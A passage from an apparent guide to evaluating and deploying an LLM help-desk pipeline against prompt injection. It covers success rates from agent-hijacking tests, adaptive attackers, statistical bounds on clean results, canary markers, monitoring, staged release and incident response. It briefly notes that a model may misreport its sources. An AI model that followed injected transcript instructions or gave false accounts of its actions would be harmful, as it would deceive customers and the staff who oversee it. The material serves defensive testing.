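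Testers also need separate results for each of the attacker's goals, according to *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In its tests, attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average across five goals, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's files. The file theft succeeded less often than average, but CAISI notes that a rare success at it could matter far more than a common success at another goal.

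### Defining failure by its effect

A test counts as a failure if the pipeline makes a forbidden write or if a planted marker appears in published text. A marker can be an unused phone number or an invented menu name that occurs nowhere else. The tester shouldn't judge by the model's own account of what it did.

Zhao and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the injected text affected the run and the attacker's goal was achieved. The first condition excludes a model's unrelated mistakes. When the goal had a concrete effect, the researchers checked the evidence it left, such as sent emails, transaction records and changed security settings.

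*Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of injection detectors, used markers to test models that summarise documents. For fraud attacks, it looked for the injected keyword or link in the summary. It then ran the same models on clean documents and subtracted the rate at which signs of an attack appeared in those summaries. The help desk's clean twins serve the same purpose. Markers can't detect a change in emphasis, so a person has to compare the two drafts and decide whether a minor fault has moved up the page.

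Test results need to count broken runs separately from resisted attacks. If the help desk counted a timeout as a resisted attack, an overloaded server would improve its score. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), a small open model sometimes replied in the wrong format. Attacks almost never succeeded in those cases, but the study warns against interpreting this as robustness. *PACE* (2026), which tests a defence for agents that use tools, reports the rate of technical failures such as timeouts separately and removes a result from the main table if that rate exceeds 5%.

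### Repeated runs and a tester who adapts

Because a model's output varies, one run per payload isn't enough. A single run will miss a payload that works one time in ten 90% of the time. Ten independent runs will expose it 65% of the time, and thirty will expose it 96% of the time. When CAISI repeated each of its five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. It tested a 2024 model, so the percentages are out of date, but the reason for repeating the runs still applies. The tester should record a payload as working if it succeeds in any run.

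The tester also has to act like an adaptive attacker. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute did this against the same model, and the attack success rate rose from 11% for the strongest existing attack to 81% for the strongest new one. They developed the new attacks on some tasks and measured them on others, so the 81% doesn't just reflect wording that suited particular tasks. The help desk can likewise set some transcripts aside for the final measurement. It should also let the tester read the code and logs, which partly makes up for real attackers having more time.

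*LLMail-Inject* (2025) gives a rough idea of how long a tester should keep trying. In this public challenge, teams that got past a text classifier first made an average of 89 unsuccessful submissions. For teams that got past a language model acting as judge, the average was 506. The numbers varied enormously between teams, and the averages leave out teams that never succeeded. Still, a tester who stops after 50 tries has been less persistent than many of the people who succeeded. The help desk should allow several hundred tries and insist on different methods, since near-duplicates of one attack add little.

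### How to read a clean result

Suppose that none of the tests fails. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is approximately p = 3/n.

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, for complications they hadn't yet seen, if *n* is greater than 30.

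The table applies the rule to the help desk's assumed 182.5 payloads a year and to an attacker who makes 50 independent tries.

| Clean trials | Failure rate below | Hijacks a year at that rate | Chance of at least one in 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2% | 3.7 | 64% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 0.4 | 10% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2 | 5% |

A test of 150 transcripts with no failures therefore can't rule out the 2% rate assumed earlier. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*. If the operator then fixes the fault, the count has to start again, because the earlier trials tested a different pipeline.

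Repeated runs of the same payload aren't independent trials. If the tester runs 30 payloads 100 times each and every payload either always works or never does, 3,000 clean runs contain only 30 trials' worth of information, and the bound is 10%. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* found a smaller effect. It estimated that an attacker's chance of at least one success in ten attempts was over 99%, but 93.6% if the attacker resent the same prompt each time. The study had only 24 samples for each condition, which left a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The raw log wasn't kept, so nobody can recalculate the intervals.

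The help desk should therefore count different payloads instead of runs. If 150 payloads are run ten times each and none works, the result supports the claim that fewer than 2% of similar payloads would work within ten tries.

The rule is also hard to apply to vendors' results. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results published by AI developers. OpenAI's came from repeated runs of one task, Anthropic's counted tasks with 30 attempts at each, and Google's allowed 5 to 30 attempts depending on the difficulty. None of these counts can be used directly as *n* in a formula that assumes independent trials. A 0% reported without a count may not mean there were no failures, since the developer could have rounded down.

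Even a correct bound on the attack success rate covers only attacks like those in the test. The 200 failed attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding test reported by VentureBeat would give an upper bound of 1.5% if they were independent, but the same model was much easier to hijack when it operated a computer through its screen. An adaptive attacker looks for the kinds of attack that the tester left out, and no number of failed attempts in the test can bound how often those succeed.

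*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing medical studies, recommends that when a study reports no adverse events, readers ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. At the help desk, a test that checked only which page each tool call changed would report no failures even if every how-to page contained a false paragraph.

### A staged release

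A clean test justifies a limited release. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving an agent more access and autonomy in phases, with continuous evaluation to decide when to expand them and when to take them back. The help desk could use these stages:

| Stage | What version 2 may do | What the operator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Publish nothing. The editor works as in version 1 while code records what version 2 would have published | How often it makes ordinary mistakes, and how many false alarms the checks raise |
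| Delayed publication | Publish each change after 24 hours unless an employee cancels it | Whether employees look at the queue and catch mistakes in time |
| Low-risk pages | Publish at once on pages where a mistake wastes a customer's time but not their money; other changes still wait | Whether customers report problems that employees missed |
| Daily cap | Publish at once on all how-to pages, up to 50 changes a day in total | Whether the alerts and sampling work on live pages |
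| Wider use | Publish more changes as the cap rises in steps | Whether they still work at full volume |

A month of shadow running would probably contain no hijack, like the 30-day trial considered earlier, so it gives little evidence about resistance to injection. That evidence has to come from the test with planted payloads. Shadow running shows how the pipeline copes with real callers, who mumble, change their minds and describe two faults at once.

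Before the release begins, the operator should write down the conditions for moving the pipeline back to an earlier stage. For example, any write outside the how-to section, any planted marker in published text or any published false contact detail could return the pipeline to shadow running the same day. Three wrong paragraphs in a week could move it back one stage. Code can enforce the first two conditions automatically, without a meeting. Written conditions are also harder to relax after several months without an incident.

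A new model, a change to the instructions or an extra field in the transcript also requires new tests and another period of shadow running.

### Logs, planted markers and alerts

Once the pipeline is live, an employee who finds a suspicious sentence should be able to trace it to a transcript within minutes. The log entries described earlier connect each write to its transcript, but a paragraph may remain in place through months of later edits. The code should therefore attach the transcript's identifier to each paragraph it inserts and preserve that identifier through every edit. If the website copies the paragraph to a chatbot or a translation, the identifier should go with it.

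Code should record this link. A model's own statement about its sources is weak evidence, because the model can cite a passage it didn't use. In their survey of agent records, Wang and colleagues distinguish between links that the surrounding software records, links that someone infers afterwards, and links that the agent declares. At the help desk, the software can record which transcript was in the input, but someone still has to infer which sentence in it caused the edit.

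The Australian Signals Directorate advises keeping logs out of an agent's reach and holding any request to delete one until a person approves it. The help desk should log at each boundary between components, as GitHub does, so that an investigator can see where an attack got through. The log will contain customers' words, so the company also has to limit who can read it and how long it keeps the entries.

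A planted marker in private data can reveal a leak. The company adds an invented customer to its account system, with a name, an account number and an email address that exist nowhere else. If any of these appears on a help page, or a message arrives at the address, data has leaked. The redesigned pipeline never gives account records to the model, so a leaked marker would also show that this separation has failed. McKerchar, in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, suggests specifying where such markers may legitimately appear, then blocking them and raising an alert if they appear anywhere else. Markers work well for detecting bulk theft but may miss an attacker who wants only one real customer's address.

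Alerts should cover unusual targets and unusual volume. At the help desk, these could include the first edit to a page in a year, several edits from one caller, or twice the normal number of changes in an hour. McKerchar recommends a period of logging to learn what is normal before turning on alerts, and shadow running provides one. For the most serious alerts, the code should pause publication before notifying an employee, since nobody may be watching at night.

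A single false paragraph on a page that changes every week wouldn't trigger any of these alerts. The log may also look normal. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an attacker acts through a trusted agent's identity, so the records appear legitimate, which delays detection.

### Sampling after publication

Someone also has to read some of what the pipeline has published. Suppose an employee reads a random 10% of the outputs and recognises 80% of the bad ones. The chance of finding a single bad page is

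0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08, or 8%.

If there are ten bad pages and each has the same independent chance of being found, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.08)^10 ≈ 0.57, or 57%.

The table adds a larger flood and the recognition rate of 13.6% from Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts.

| Bad pages | Chance of finding at least one if the reader recognises 80% | Same chance if the reader recognises 13.6% |
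|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 1% |
| 10 | 57% | 13% |
| 50 | 98% | 50% |

Sampling therefore works much better against floods than against single targeted attacks. It will probably miss one false procedure on one page, and the company would have to read 62.5% of everything it publishes to have a 50% chance of finding that page. In a flood, the reader needs to find only one bad page, because the company can then use the log to find the others.

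If all ten pages contain the same plausible sentence, a reader who misses it once will probably miss it every time. In the extreme case, where the reader catches either every copy or none, the chance of finding the attack is about 52%. This is the 65% chance that the sample includes at least one copy, multiplied by the 80% chance that the reader catches it. It is only slightly lower than the 57% for independent readings, so the independence assumption matters less here than the reader's skill.

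The reader may find no bad pages in a month's sample even when many were published. If 35 bad pages were published and the reader had an 8% chance of finding each one, the reader would miss all of them about 5% of the time.

Reading a tenth of the 460 unread drafts would also add 46 a day to the editor's usual 40, cutting the time for each from 12 minutes to under six. The company could concentrate on changes that look unusual, but it should keep part of the sample random. Otherwise, an attacker who learns what looks unusual can avoid being read. While changes are still subject to a delay, the employee should read the sample before the delay runs out, because finding a bad page then takes no more work and protects every reader.

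### Incident response

The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to develop and test procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from a compromised agent. The help desk can rehearse by planting a false paragraph on the test website and timing how long its staff take to complete the following steps.

1. **Stop publishing.** An employee turns off all automatic writes with one switch that the model and its login can't reach. The same switch should stop the chatbot and the translation job from taking new text from the help pages. Before anyone repairs a page, the employee saves a copy of it with the logs.
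2. **Revoke credentials.** The company cancels the pipeline's website login and every other key that the run could have reached. Someone then tries the old keys to confirm that they no longer work. Cline's management page showed no active tokens while the exposed one still worked.
3. **Find every output from the same source.** The employee searches the logs for the same transcript, caller, phone number and wording, then follows the paragraph identifiers into later edits and other systems.
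4. **Restore old versions.** Each affected page goes back to the last version from before the first bad edit, because newer versions may have copied the false text. An employee then reapplies the good changes by hand.
5. **Correct the record.** The page should state what was wrong and when, including the false number if there was one, so that a customer who wrote it down can recognise it. The company also corrects the chatbot's stored text and the translations.
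6. **Notify those affected.** These include customers who may have followed the false advice and anyone whose details appeared. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation generally gives a company 72 hours after it learns of a personal data breach to report it to the regulator.

Afterwards, the tester adds the payload and several variations to the test set, and the pipeline starts again with shadow running.

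Restoring a page doesn't recall everything the pipeline has released. If the pipeline emails its updates to subscribers, the company can send a correction but can't remove the first message from their inboxes. Installed software stays on people's machines after the publisher withdraws it, and the unauthorised Cline package was available for about eight hours. Search engines, archives and other people's AI assistants may keep copies of a help page, and a customer may have a screenshot. Mistakes in these outputs can only usefully be stopped before release, so a company that can't have a person approve each output should at least keep the delay permanently.
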